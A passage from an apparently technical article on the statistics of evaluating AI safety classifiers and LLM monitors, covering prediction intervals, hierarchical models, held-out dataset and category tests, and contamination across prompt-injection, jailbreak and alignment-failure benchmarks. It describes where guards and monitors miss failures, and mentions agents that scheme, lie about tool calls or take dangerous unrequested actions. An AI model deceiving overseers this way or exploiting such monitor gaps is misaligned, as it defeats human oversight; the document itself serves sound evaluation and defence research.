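If we treat sampling noise as negligible, M for the neural network is −0.86, τ is 7.39, SE(M) is 7.39/√17 = 1.79 and t is 2.12. The confidence interval runs from −4.7 to +2.9, the same as when we resampled tasks. The prediction interval runs from −17.0 to +15.3, so on a new dataset of the same kind, the neural network might be far worse or far better than the logistic regression.

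More tasks would narrow the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval. With 1,700 datasets and the same average and spread, the confidence interval would run from −1.2 to −0.5, so the neural network would almost certainly be slightly worse on average. The prediction interval would still run from −15.4 to +13.6.

This contrast is common in medicine. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) cites a survey of Cochrane meta-analyses whose confidence intervals excluded zero. In about 70% of them, the prediction interval included no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. In 20%, it included an opposite effect at least as large as the average one.

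The prediction interval above is for the true difference on the new task. Predicting the measured difference on an actual test set requires adding the test set's sampling variance under the square root. For a test set the size of HarmBench (400 prompts), the interval widens to about −18.6 to +16.9.

### Checking the normal model

The model gives the neural network about a 46% chance of improving on a new dataset, but the network improved on 11 of the 17 datasets, or 65%. The model also predicts that three or four of the 17 differences will lie within two points of zero, whereas 11 do.

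Both errors arise because llmail alone accounts for 70% of the variance. This makes the fitted normal distribution much too wide for the other datasets, yet a loss as large as llmail's would still have only about a 1 in 400 chance under it.

A direct check is to leave out one dataset at a time, calculate a prediction interval from the other 16, and see whether it contains the missing result. It does for 16 of the 17 datasets, or 94%, which is almost exactly the interval's stated coverage rate. The exception is llmail, where the interval runs from −7.8 to +9.2 and the actual difference was −25.6. An analyst who had tested only the other 16 datasets would have had no warning of a result that far below zero.

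Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, replace the normal distribution with a Student t-distribution, whose heavier tails can accommodate a few extreme results without widening the middle as much. They also treat differences of less than one point as practically equivalent to zero. They draw thousands of plausible values for the average, the spread and the heaviness of the tails. For each draw, they work out whether a loss, practical equivalence or a gain is most likely on the next dataset. If the same outcome is most likely in more than 95% of the draws, they accept it as the conclusion.

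The t-distribution fits these differences better, but it is symmetric, so it makes a 25-point gain as likely as a similar loss. The decision rule is also poor for safety. A classifier that gained two points on nine of ten tasks and lost 25 on the tenth would be worse on average, but it would probably pass because a gain is the most likely outcome.

### Few tasks and lopsided results

Estimates of τ are unreliable when there are few tasks. Even with 17, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.5 to 11.3 points, and that assumes normality. Deeks and colleagues suggest prediction intervals only for about five studies or more, because with fewer they can look "spuriously wide or spuriously narrow". With only three tasks, the neural network's prediction interval would depend heavily on which three were used. It would run from −1.2 to +2.4 points with safeguard, dolly_15k and openorca, but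 from −95 to +85 with llmail, jayavibhav and mosscap.

An older version of the formula uses k − 2 degrees of freedom. With 17 tasks the change is trivial, but with three it triples the width of the interval. Kronthaler and Held call such adjustments "relatively arbitrary" and propose an interval that allows directly for the uncertainty in τ. Their computer program repeats these steps 100,000 times:

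1. Draw a random number from the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Replace each v_i in Q with v_i + τ², and find the τ² that makes Q equal to that number.
2. Draw a plausible average, using a method named after Edgington that adds up one p-value from each study.
3. Draw a new effect from a normal distribution with that average and that τ.

The prediction interval is the middle 95% of the new effects. In simulations with 3 to 50 studies, it usually contained close to 95% of future effects when there were more than three studies. The older interval contained too few future effects when heterogeneity was low or moderate and there were 5 to 50 studies, but it did well when heterogeneity was high.

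The two methods can give very different results. Kronthaler and Held applied both to seven trials of corticosteroids for patients in hospital with COVID-19. The estimated τ² was only 0.03, but its confidence interval ran from 0 to 2.13. The older method gave a 9% chance that the drugs would bring no benefit or cause harm in a new setting, and the new method gave 26%.

Edgington's method also limits the influence of extreme results, because each study contributes a p-value between 0 and 1 however extreme its effect. With the spread fixed at 7.4 points, it puts the centre of the neural network's differences at about +0.2 instead of −0.9. The higher estimate is an improvement only if the llmail result is a one-off rather than the first sign of a recurring problem.

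The new interval can be lopsided, but only when the uncertainty about the average is lopsided. The last step still uses a normal distribution, so the method cannot reproduce a long tail of losses. Kronthaler and Held found that coverage fell only slightly when the true effects were skewed. But their simulated effects had a skewness of about −0.8, which is much milder than the −2.4 of the neural network's differences.

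On the seven unfamiliar types of failure in the MOOD benchmark, the detectors' gains over the guard model average 7.9 points and the largest loss is 0.6, but the standard prediction interval for a new type runs from −15.6 to +31.3. The guard model caught fewer than 3% of the failures on three of the seven types, so a loss of 15 points is impossible there. Calculating the interval in log-odds avoids predicting impossible losses.

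### The probability of acceptable performance

Medical researchers face much the same problem when they test a prediction model, such as a formula for a patient's risk of dying after surgery, at many hospitals. The average performance is of limited use to a hospital outside the study. Researchers can therefore also report a prediction interval for the pooled score (often an AUROC) and the probability that the score at a new hospital will reach an acceptable level. They usually calculate these on the log-odds scale and convert the results back.

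The same report is easy to produce for a safety classifier. On the six all-malicious datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie*, the logistic regression's recall ranges from 42.8% to 98.9%. In log-odds, the six results have an average of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 1.72. Suppose that an operator would accept a recall of 70%. The report would then be:

| Summary | Logistic regression |
|---|---:|
| Pooled recall | 82% |
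| 95% confidence interval | 42% to 96% |
| 95% prediction interval | 4% to 99.8% |
| Probability of at least 70% recall on a new attack dataset | 63% |

The pooled recall of 82% is higher than the simple average of 73% because averaging in log-odds gives more weight to results near 100%. The pooled figure describes recall on a typical dataset, not the share of all attacks caught. The prediction interval covers nearly every possible result, which is discouraging but fair given how much the six datasets differ. The last row is the most useful for making a decision, and it agrees with a simple count, as recall was above 70% on four of the six datasets.

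The required level could also be a difference, such as a loss of no more than five points when switching to the neural network. The normal model gives a 70% chance of meeting that level on a new dataset, but 15 of the 17 observed results (88%) met it. The gap is again due to llmail, which makes the model predict too many moderate losses. Reporting the plain count beside the modelled probability is useful because a large disagreement suggests that the distribution is wrong.

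### Bayesian hierarchical models

The random-effects model is a simple hierarchical model, with prompts grouped within tasks. Evaluations of AI systems often have more levels. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for data in which several models answer each question repeatedly, and the questions belong to subdomains and domains. The framework uses individual right and wrong answers, and models the log-odds of a right answer as a sum of effects from the different levels. Its Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for each unknown quantity and updates it with the data.

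Luettgau and colleagues contrast this with averaging the answers before running a t-test, which hides variation at lower levels and can make conclusions overconfident. They recommend hierarchical models particularly for expensive tests of AI agents, which may have fewer than 20 results each. A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares the approach with a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. On a benchmark for agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

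The stability comes from partial pooling, which pulls each task's estimate towards the average. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives the formula for a model's performance on different groups of people. In the notation for tasks, it is

adjusted difference = μ + [τ² / (τ² + v_i)] × (d_i − μ)

When a test set is large, v_i is small and pooling barely changes the estimate. The loss on llmail goes from 25.6 points to 25.4, while the gain on the much smaller HarmBench goes from 2.0 to 1.5. Pooling improves accuracy on average, and Corani and colleagues prove that this also holds for cross-validation results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a safety study of whether language models help novices with laboratory work, fitted statistical models with and without partial pooling across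 its five tasks and chose a pooled one after a cross-validation test.

For safety classifiers, however, pooling can hide the failures that matter. Suppose a tester has only 50 examples of a new attack and the neural network does 20 points worse on them. The sampling variance is about 90, so the formula shrinks the estimated loss to about 8 points. That is the best guess if the new attack resembles the others, but it is badly wrong if the attack exploits a real weakness. Using a Student t-distribution would shrink the estimate less, and testing more examples would be better still.

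Priors can also decide the result. Longjohn and colleagues give an example with three tasks, in which model B is truly better than model A on the first and equal on the others. B gets 115 of 200 questions right on the first task and A gets 100. They get equal numbers right on the other two, which have 10,000 and 20,000 questions. A bootstrap interval for the average difference includes zero, while a Bayesian interval correctly favours B. But the prior for A was centred on an accuracy of 50% and the prior for B on 52.5%, each with the weight of about 4,000 questions. With both priors centred on 50%, B's estimated advantage would have fallen from 1.3 points to about 0.1, which is far too small to establish which model was better. Prior knowledge can help when it is correct, but a developer could easily use such a prior to favour a new product.

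*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends hierarchical models for a related reason. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population, because the second comparison must also account for the uncertainty from which questions were chosen. The same distinction applies to the choice of datasets.

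### Explaining the spread

So far τ has measured ignorance. If some feature of the tasks explains part of the variation, predictions can be more precise. Meta-regression adds the feature x_i to the model:

d_i = β₀ + β₁x_i + u_i + e_i

The feature might be the distance between a task's prompts and the nearest training data, measured, for example, in a language model's activations. If β₁ is negative, the new classifier's advantage shrinks as this distance grows. The remaining τ covers only the variation that distance does not explain.

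A simpler feature already makes a great difference to the running comparison, namely whether the dataset contains attacks, harmless prompts or both.

| Datasets | Number | Average difference | Standard deviation | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All malicious | 6 | −3.6 | 12.3 | −38 to +31 |
| Mixed | 6 | +1.0 | 3.1 | −8 to +10 |
| All harmless | 5 | +0.2 | 1.1 | −3 to +3 |

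The averages are too uncertain to tell apart, but the spread is more than ten times as large for attacks as for harmless prompts. The original interval of −17 to +15 is therefore far too wide for a new set of harmless prompts and too narrow for a new set of attacks. Neither the standard model nor an ordinary meta-regression would correct this, because the first assumes the same τ for every task and the second assumes the same residual τ. The simplest solution is to fit attacks and harmless prompts separately, although this leaves very few datasets in each group.

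*What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods for predicting the time until an event, such as a patient's death, on 49 datasets. Its regression uses dataset features such as the number of records and the number of variables. Deep learning did better on larger datasets but worse on those with more variables than records, so a user can get some idea of which method suits a new dataset.

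Their model gives each dataset its own random intercept, which represents how hard the dataset is for all methods alike. This intercept cancels out when the model compares two methods on the same dataset, so the predicted difference depends only on the measured features, as if they explained all of its variation between datasets. To get a valid prediction interval for a per-task difference, an analyst would also have to let each method's advantage vary randomly between datasets.

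Measured features may explain very little of the variation in results. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions against the results of new studies, which evaluations of classifiers rarely do. It used published studies of infants to predict the results of two large projects that repeated the research at 104 and 33 sites. Meta-regression improved predictions in simulations when the measured features explained some of the variation and the new sites differed on them, but it helped little in the two real projects. In the smaller project, where all sites followed nearly the same procedure, none of the models produced 95% prediction intervals that contained 95% of the results. Li and colleagues suspect that unmeasured factors caused much of the variation.

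With 17 datasets, an analyst who tried dozens of features would almost certainly find one that seemed to explain the result on llmail. Deeks and colleagues advise choosing features before looking at the results and treating any found later as a hypothesis. For a safety classifier, testing that hypothesis would mean collecting new datasets that differ on the feature.

### If benchmarks are not a random sample

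All these predictions assume that the new task is exchangeable with the tested ones, meaning that before seeing any results, an analyst would have no reason to expect a larger or smaller difference on one task than on another. Kronthaler and Held point out that without a common distribution there is no basis for a prediction interval.

The assumption is hard to defend for safety benchmarks. Researchers use public datasets, many of which contain older attacks, while attackers look for new attacks that work against current classifiers. *When Benchmarks Lie* warns that results may be too optimistic or too pessimistic if the datasets do not resemble real traffic, and that its tests do not measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

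The average can be wrong as well as the spread. Li and colleagues cite a comparison of published meta-analyses with large replication projects on 15 topics in psychology. The effects in the meta-analyses were on average nearly three times as large as those in the replications, probably because journals prefer positive results. An interval centred on an inflated average will miss too many new results even if τ is right.

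Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, object that HiBayES implicitly assumes that the test data represent actual use. To address this, their method weights the results by an operational profile, a term from software engineering for a list of the kinds of task users bring and how often each occurs. It also replaces the single prior with a range of priors and reports the resulting range of conclusions.

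The profile can change which classifier looks better. The neural network averages 0.2 points better on the harmless datasets and 3.6 points worse on the all-malicious ones. If those averages held in use, it would make fewer mistakes overall when less than about 5% of prompts were malicious, and more mistakes otherwise. (This counts a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, which few operators would accept.)

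Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also ask for the probability that a system will handle a whole series of future tasks without failing, which is a stricter standard than average accuracy. A classifier that catches 99% of attacks has a 37% chance of stopping every one of 100 independent attacks. This calculation assumes that tasks arrive independently from a fixed profile, but attackers who find a gap will change their attacks.

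Without exchangeability, a prediction interval still describes the tested tasks. Deeks and colleagues consider this the more useful interpretation, as a summary of how much the true effects vary among the included studies. An interval of −17 to +15 then means that the neural network's advantage depends heavily on the dataset, but the 95% no longer applies to the next dataset. Such a wide interval gives an operator good reason to test both classifiers on the kinds of text they will have to screen. A narrow interval is less informative, because the benchmark's datasets may be too similar to one another.

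## What to leave out of training: a dataset, a task family or a domain

How well past results predict a classifier's performance on a new task depends on how new the task is to the classifier. In a benchmark, the tester controls how new the test data is by choosing what to leave out of training. The table shows four choices for testing on HarmBench, one of the 17 datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie*.

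| What the tester leaves out | Related data still in training | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all prompts | About 320 of HarmBench's 400 requests | The classifier works on more prompts from the same sources |
| The dataset | AdvBench, with 520 similar requests | It works on new data of a known kind |
| The task family (direct harmful requests) | Jailbreaks, hidden instructions, password extraction | It works on a new kind of harm |
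| The domain (everything addressed to a chatbot) | Other settings, such as transcripts of AI agents | It works in a new setting |

Ordinary five-fold cross-validation leaves out a random fifth of the prompts and repeats this until every prompt has served as test data. Leave-one-dataset-out leaves out a whole dataset each time, and leave-one-category-out leaves out a whole task family. Each procedure requires a new classifier for every part left out, so larger units need less computation but give fewer results. Fomin's benchmark has 17 datasets and about half a dozen categories, while a study of domains may have only one or two domains, which is too few to calculate a prediction interval for the next one.

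### Three procedures on one benchmark

Fomin applied the first three procedures to a logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The pooled AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 with one dataset left out. Leaving out a whole category lowered it by a further 2.8 points, to about 0.884. Six of the datasets come with an official test set, and the AUROC on these was 0.997, so a separate test file is no harder than a random split if it comes from the same source.

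Cross-validation was also a poor guide to which language model to use. Of the four models in Fomin's main comparison, Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest AUROC under cross-validation, slightly behind two small Qwen models at 0.998. With one dataset left out of training, Llama scored 0.912, well above the Qwen models' 0.845 and 0.829.

Some of the fall from 0.996 to 0.912 may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately fitted classifiers. This is less of a problem in cross-validation, where all five classifiers learn from the same mix of sources. But accuracy, which doesn't require comparing scores between classifiers, also fell by 1.2 to 25.4 points on the six datasets with official test sets.

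### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

A classifier can do very well in cross-validation by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. Fomin trained a second logistic regression to identify a prompt's dataset from the same activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 original datasets (two of which Fomin merges elsewhere).

In Fomin's benchmark, 11 of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so knowing which dataset a prompt comes from is nearly enough to know its label. Suppose a classifier identified every dataset perfectly and gave each prompt a score equal to the share of malicious prompts in its dataset. It would have an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.97 without detecting a single attack, but it would have no basis for scoring prompts from an unfamiliar dataset.

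The real classifier may not work this way. Fomin deleted the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the datasets. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, with changes ranging from a gain of 21.4 points on llmail to a loss of 34.4 on injecagent. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. If the directions that identify datasets carried only shortcuts, deleting them should have raised accuracy, so the features that identify datasets seem to overlap with those that identify attacks. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Six other standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight in training, did not close the gap either.

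Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence from another set of probes in *False Sense of Security*. They found that the probes relied on trigger words and typical patterns of instruction, and that simple classifiers based on short sequences of words did about as well. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from their training datasets, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 points on other datasets.

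### Dataset or category?

Fomin prefers to leave out one dataset at a time because results vary more within categories than between them. When tested this way, the classifier catches 90.8% of AdvBench but 42.8% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. The gap between the best and worst dataset is 48 points for harmful requests, 36 for hidden instructions and 23 for jailbreaks, while the averages for the three categories lie within 9 points of one another. Results evidently depend a great deal on format, wording and style, which a category's name does not capture.

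The results with whole categories left out are a good test of this argument.

| Category | One dataset left out (%) | Whole category left out (%) | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench) | 71.1 | 44.6 | −26.5 |
| Jailbreaks (wildjailbreak, yanismiraoui) | 70.8 | 69.8 | −1.0 |
| Hidden instructions (BIPIA, injecagent, llmail) | 62.3 | 61.6 | −0.7 |
| Harmless prompts (five datasets) | 94.2 | 90.5 | −3.7 |

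(The accuracies with one dataset left out differ a little from Fomin's main results, which would give about 70% for harmful requests and 68% for hidden instructions.)

The loss on harmful requests is too large for HarmBench alone to explain. The classifier originally caught only 42.8% of HarmBench, so even a fall to zero would account for at most 21 of the 26.5 points. Accuracy on AdvBench must therefore have dropped by at least ten points when HarmBench was left out of training. Fomin attributes this to the two datasets lying close together in activation space. The 90.8% on AdvBench thus measures accuracy on new data of a known kind, after the classifier had learned from 400 rather similar requests, and is not a sound forecast for a new kind of harm.

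Fomin's argument about variation supports reporting a separate score for each dataset, because when one dataset scores 90.8% and another 42.8%, their average describes neither. It doesn't justify leaving out one dataset while keeping the rest of its category in training. A tester can remove a whole category and still score its datasets separately, as Fomin did for the sign test on 16 differences. For a claim about new kinds of harm, this is better than leaving out single datasets.

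The small losses on jailbreaks and hidden instructions are weaker evidence of generalization than they seem. Two other datasets, jayavibhav and qualifire, also contain jailbreaks, and together they have about 7,000 malicious prompts. Fomin puts them in a separate mixed category, so they presumably stayed in training. If they did, the one-point loss does not show that the classifier can recognise jailbreaks without having seen any.

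For hidden instructions, the average hides changes in both directions. Accuracy on llmail rose by 9.9 points when BIPIA and injecagent were also left out of training, so accuracy on those two must have fallen by an average of 6 or 7 points. The llmail result shows that removing more training data does not always make a test harder. Fomin suggests that BIPIA and injecagent had been adding a confusing signal. That is possible, but accuracy on llmail also rose sharply when Fomin deleted the 16 directions and fell sharply when Fomin read the activations at a different token, so it may just be unusually sensitive to any change.

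Fomin put exact duplicates across datasets at 10.5%, all of them harmless prompts that appear in more than one of the harmless datasets. Contrary to Fomin's claim, leave-one-dataset-out can't eliminate the resulting leak between training and test data, because the copy of a held-out prompt is in another dataset, which stays in training. Leaving out all five harmless datasets does eliminate the leak, which may account for some of the 3.7-point loss.

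### Adding failure types to the training data

Names are a poor guide to which test sets belong to the same family. A more direct method is to add one test set to the training data and see which others improve. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, did this with MOOD, their benchmark of seven unfamiliar types of failure. They wanted to know whether more varied training data would make a guard model better at recognising failures of a type it had never seen. The experiment had three parts:

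1. They added one failure type to the usual training data, trained a guard model, and measured its recall on the other six types. They repeated this for all seven types.
2. For each type, they counted the failures caught by at least one of the six guard models that had trained on a different type. They call this the union.
3. For each type, they trained a single guard model on the other six types together, which they call all-but-one.

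Adding one type to the training data sometimes improved recall on another, often because the two were similar. For example, training on either of the two sets about dishonest tool use improved recall on the other. Feng and colleagues point out that they chose the seven types to differ from the original training data, not from each other.

The union and the all-but-one model both benefit from such resemblances. If the all-but-one model catches many more failures than the union, it must have learned something from the combination of types that it could not have learned from any single one. This happened with hidden tool use and scheming. On most of the other types the two did about equally well, and Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied training data alone.

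However, the comparison is slightly unfair to the all-but-one models. Each guard model's threshold allows false alarms on 1% of ordinary safe conversations, so a union of six could raise them on as many as 6%. The extra alarms can only help the union's recall, so the benefit of variety may be somewhat larger than it looks.

It is also unclear whether the guard models learned to recognise deception or just to flag any conversation with a tool call. The added sets contain only unsafe conversations, and the 1% limit applies to ordinary chats, so a model that flagged every tool call might have done just as well on these sets. Adding harmless conversations with tool calls to the test would distinguish the two.

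A tester who wants to make a claim about new types of failure should treat the two sets about tools as one family. If they leave out only hidden tool use, the guard model has still learned from 1,458 conversations in which the assistant is dishonest about missing tools. A good score would show only that the model can handle a variation on a known failure.

Feng and colleagues checked whether the original training data contained any of the seven types. They had a language model read sample conversations and look for each type's defining feature, such as lying about a failed tool call. It usually found the feature in fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those matches were false positives. The same check would be useful after trying to remove a task family from training, because an archive of ordinary chats may contain a few examples under another label.

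### From chats to agent transcripts

Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tested transfer between domains. They trained Qwen3 language models on about 50,000 synthetic chats to answer whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. They then tested whether the models could tell, from transcripts of AI agents doing programming tasks, if the agent had also done something dangerous that nobody had asked for. In the second domain, the suspect is the AI instead of the user, the text is a series of messages and tool calls instead of a short exchange, and the labelling rule is different. The two domains mainly share their subject, computers.

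Training on the cyberattack chats closed 75% of the gap, meaning that it improved AUROC by 75% as much as training on agent transcripts did. Training on chats about chemical weapons closed less of the gap, as did training on classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

The film reviews are a useful control because a model that has to answer 1 or 0 may improve simply by getting used to the task format, in which case training on film reviews would help too. In another test, the classifier had to spot a model working on a hidden maths problem while it reasoned about a biology question. Training on film reviews helped surprisingly much there, partly because the untrained model's scores were so badly calibrated. If Martin and Roger had tried only the cyberattack chats, they could easily have mistaken this kind of gain for knowledge about harm.

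The 75% figure depends on how the experiment was set up. The models read a description of the new task before classifying each transcript, whereas Fomin's probes have to infer the new rule from old examples. The comparison classifier also faced a fairly hard test. It was trained on agent transcripts from AgentDojo and RogueEval, and Martin and Roger tested it in two other environments, BashBench and IAC. It had at most a few thousand training transcripts, less than a tenth of the number of chats. A better comparison classifier would have made the gap larger and the 75% share smaller.

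Data from a distant domain can also supplement scarce data from the target domain. Martin and Roger added increasing numbers of cyberattack chats to a fixed set of agent transcripts, and performance on new transcripts was still improving at 14 chats per transcript. This is a weaker kind of generalization, since the classifier had already seen the target domain, but it may be the more common situation for a developer with a few hundred real incidents.

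All these results come from a small set of tasks and mostly from one family of models. The 75% is a single observation of transfer from one domain to another, and the lower figures for the other training sets suggest that transfer depends heavily on how similar the domains are.

Researchers also use "domain" for much smaller changes. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) introduces PolicyGuard-4B, a classifier that checks whether a web agent has broken a written policy. Its developers left each of the five domains in their data out of training in turn. Accuracy was about 93% on the domains in training and 90.8% on the one left out, a far smaller gap than on most of Fomin's datasets. The developers take this as evidence that the classifier does not depend on quirks of the data, because templates specific to one domain would not have helped with another.

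However, all five domains share templates, which would have helped the classifier on the domain left out of training. *UniGuard* reports results for the same classifier on data from other teams. PolicyGuard-4B has an F1 of 87.6 on its developers' own benchmark, 72.0 on DynaBench, which also supplies written policies, and only 7.1 on ATBench, a collection of agent transcripts. An operator who relied on the two-point loss between domains would not expect such a large drop.

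### New policies

Martin and Roger found two failures that leaving out a domain may not reveal, which they call sticking and overflowing. In sticking, a model trained to flag cyberattacks kept flagging them after the question was changed to "is the user French?", even though it had answered that question correctly before training. In overflowing, a model that was supposed to flag only cyberattacks began to flag chemical harm and misinformation as well. In both cases the model had learned a rule from its training examples and relied too little on the prompt. Further training on general instructions largely fixed both problems.

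Sticking did not affect the agent transcripts, apparently because they looked so unlike the training chats. A new rule can therefore be harder to apply to familiar text than to unfamiliar text, even though the second case is further from training. Leaving more out of training does not test for this, so a tester has to keep the texts and change the rule.

For guards that read a written policy, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the policy is another unit that can be left out of training. The tester removes a policy and every label based on it, and a good result supports the claim that the guard can apply a policy it has never seen. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for such guards, has three levels, and nearly all models score lower on each successive level. The last level uses entirely new policy frameworks. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 23.6% when it had to apply a whole policy at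 once and 52.4% when it received one rule at a time. So a guard may apply each new rule reasonably well on its own and still fail to combine them.

It is much easier to raise a classifier's score on a benchmark by training on some of that benchmark's policies. When UniGuard's developers added training data based on policies from PolicyGuardBench, F1 rose from 64.8 to 70.3 on that benchmark's test set, where the kind of policy was now familiar, but by only 0.4 points on DynaBench, which has different policies.

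### New interfaces

The same harmful intention can appear in a user's request, a chatbot's answer, a long conversation or the log of an agent's actions. *UniGuard* treats these as different interfaces to the same case. It took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets, used a language model to rewrite them as conversations, agent logs and multi-agent logs, and trained a small guard to represent all versions of a case similarly.

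*UniGuard* distinguishes five ways a test input can be new: a type of interface that was absent from training, a familiar type in a new file format, a new policy, a new combination of familiar elements, or new content such as an unfamiliar kind of harm. These distinctions are helpful because "unseen" could mean any of the five. The guard's F1 on ATBench was 66.4, against 9.8 for the guard model it was built from. But about 6,000 of the 8,482 training examples were logs of one or more agents, so ATBench tests a new format for a familiar type of interface. The paper explicitly does not claim that the guard can handle entirely new kinds of harm.

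To measure what each interface contributes, the developers removed them from training one at a time:

| Interface left out of training | F1 on ATBench |
|---|---:|
| None | 66.4 |
| User prompts | 66.2 |
| Logs of one agent | 62.4 |
| Logs of several agents | 63.1 |

Removing one agent's logs from training lowers the score by only four points, but the logs of several other agents remain, and they contain the same kinds of tool calls and failures. AdvBench and HarmBench overlap in much the same way. The closest thing to a test without any agent logs is the original guard model, which had learned only from prompts and answers. It scored 9.8, but it also lacked the rest of UniGuard's training.

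Part of the 57-point gain on ATBench could come from the trained guard flagging more agent logs, whether or not they are unsafe. The original guard's F1 of 9.8 means that it flagged very few of the unsafe transcripts. As on GuardSet-X, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7 if half the transcripts were unsafe, slightly more than the trained guard. Recall at a fixed false positive rate would show how much of the gain comes from flagging more logs overall.

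### Clusters of near-duplicates

The smallest useful unit to leave out is a group of near-identical prompts. Attack collections contain many such groups because people reuse successful jailbreaks with a word or two changed. A random split puts some copies in training and others in the test set, where even a classifier that had only memorised the training copies would catch them.

*Gate AI* describes an automatic way to keep such copies together. The software breaks each prompt into overlapping strings of five characters and compares prompts by their Jaccard similarity, the number of strings they share divided by the number that occur in either. Prompts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more go into the same cluster. If A meets that threshold with B, and B with C, all three go into one cluster. The evaluators then run five-fold cross-validation twice, once with prompts assigned to folds at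 random and once with each cluster kept in a single fold. The difference in F1 between the two runs estimates how much the copies inflate the score.

This catches only light editing. A prompt of 100 characters contains 96 overlapping strings of five characters. Replacing one five-letter word in the middle changes nine of them, so the two versions share 87 of 105 distinct strings, a similarity of 0.83. Replacing two such words lowers the similarity to 0.68, and the software no longer links the prompts. *Gate AI* acknowledges that this method also misses paraphrases and translations, and plans to add measures that compare meaning.

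Keeping clusters whole supports only the claim that the classifier does more than memorise prompts, because each dataset's format and style are still in training. The evaluators therefore also leave out one dataset at a time. They found that performance was well below average on ilion-bench, a benchmark with an unusual role-playing structure. This result shows that the average F1 across left-out datasets is not a bound on the loss from unfamiliar data, although the evaluators describe it as one.

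### Ready-made guards and contamination

All these procedures require control over the training data, which outsiders do not have for a ready-made guard. They often do not know what the data was. A dataset that is new to one guard may have been in another's training data. Researchers call this contamination when the dataset is used for testing.

A dataset left out of a guard's training may still have been in the pretraining data of the language model on which the guard is built. According to *Gate AI*, deepset, safeguard and BIPIA almost certainly appear in the pretraining data of every detector based on a modern language model, because they are widely available online. All three are among Fomin's 17 datasets. When Fomin leaves out deepset, the logistic regression is not trained on it, but Llama-3.1-8B, which supplies the activations, may have been.

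Feng and colleagues accept this limitation. They argue that a guard learns what counts as unsafe mainly from its later training on labelled examples, so removing a type of failure from those examples reasonably simulates an unforeseen one. Their results give this some support, because the guard caught fewer than 3% of the failures on three of the seven types. Whatever its language model had read about insecure code or dishonest tool use helped it little.

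Unknown labelled data is a greater concern because it can teach a guard the right answers directly. *LPG* (2026), which presents another guard that reads written policies, reports scores of 96.4 on HarmBench and 84.1 on WildGuardTest, and describes these as the best among models for which the benchmark is out of distribution. This restriction is sensible, but it depends on developers disclosing their training data accurately.

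Contamination also biases the per-task difference, d_i. On HarmBench, for example, d_i will be too low if only the baseline has trained on the benchmark, and too high if only the new classifier has. The bias is probably smaller when a developer compares a fine-tuned guard with the guard it started from, as in *UniGuard*, because both have the same earlier training. Each guard's own score may still be inflated.

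MOOD avoids the problem by restricting its training set. Its results are reliable evidence about a training method, but they don't show how often a commercial guard would miss the same failures. Even if testers found failures that were new to a commercial guard, publishing them would soon make them training data for the next version.

Testers can instead write new attacks after a guard's release, as Young did on a small scale with 145 prompts. They can then be confident that the guard wasn't trained on those texts. It is much harder to establish whether its training included the same kind of attack, so a good score supports a claim that the guard generalizes to new data, but not necessarily to a new kind of harm.

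## Counting and weighting datasets that resemble each other

Whatever helps a classifier on one jailbreak dataset probably helps it on others, so good results on ten of them are not ten independent confirmations that it generalizes. Suppose a new classifier gains 2 points on each of ten jailbreak datasets and loses 3 points on each of five other datasets, each from a different task family. It improves on 10 of the 15 datasets, and its macro average is +0.3. If each family counts once, it improves on one of six and averages −2.2. The jailbreak datasets dominate the first pair of figures because researchers have published more of them.

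An operator who worries only about jailbreaks can still treat the ten datasets as ten pieces of evidence. Their resemblance becomes a problem when someone uses them to support a claim about other kinds of attack.

*When Benchmarks Lie* started with 18 datasets, two of which, Mosscap and Gandalf, contain attempts to extract the same password, protected by the same instructions to the model. Fomin merged Gandalf's 114 prompts into Mosscap so that password extraction counts only once. Most resemblances are less obvious than this one. Fomin warns that if datasets share a methodology, leaving out one at a time will understate how much performance drops in real use.

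### The design effect

Survey statisticians have a simple formula for the information lost when observations resemble each other. Suppose a family contains m datasets, the true per-task differences have variance σ², and the differences on any two datasets in the family have correlation ρ. The variance of the family's average is then

(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. It equals 1 when the datasets are unrelated and m when they are interchangeable. Dividing m by it gives the effective number of tasks, which is the number of unrelated datasets that would determine the average equally well. For ten datasets:

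| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective number of tasks | Limit with unlimited datasets |
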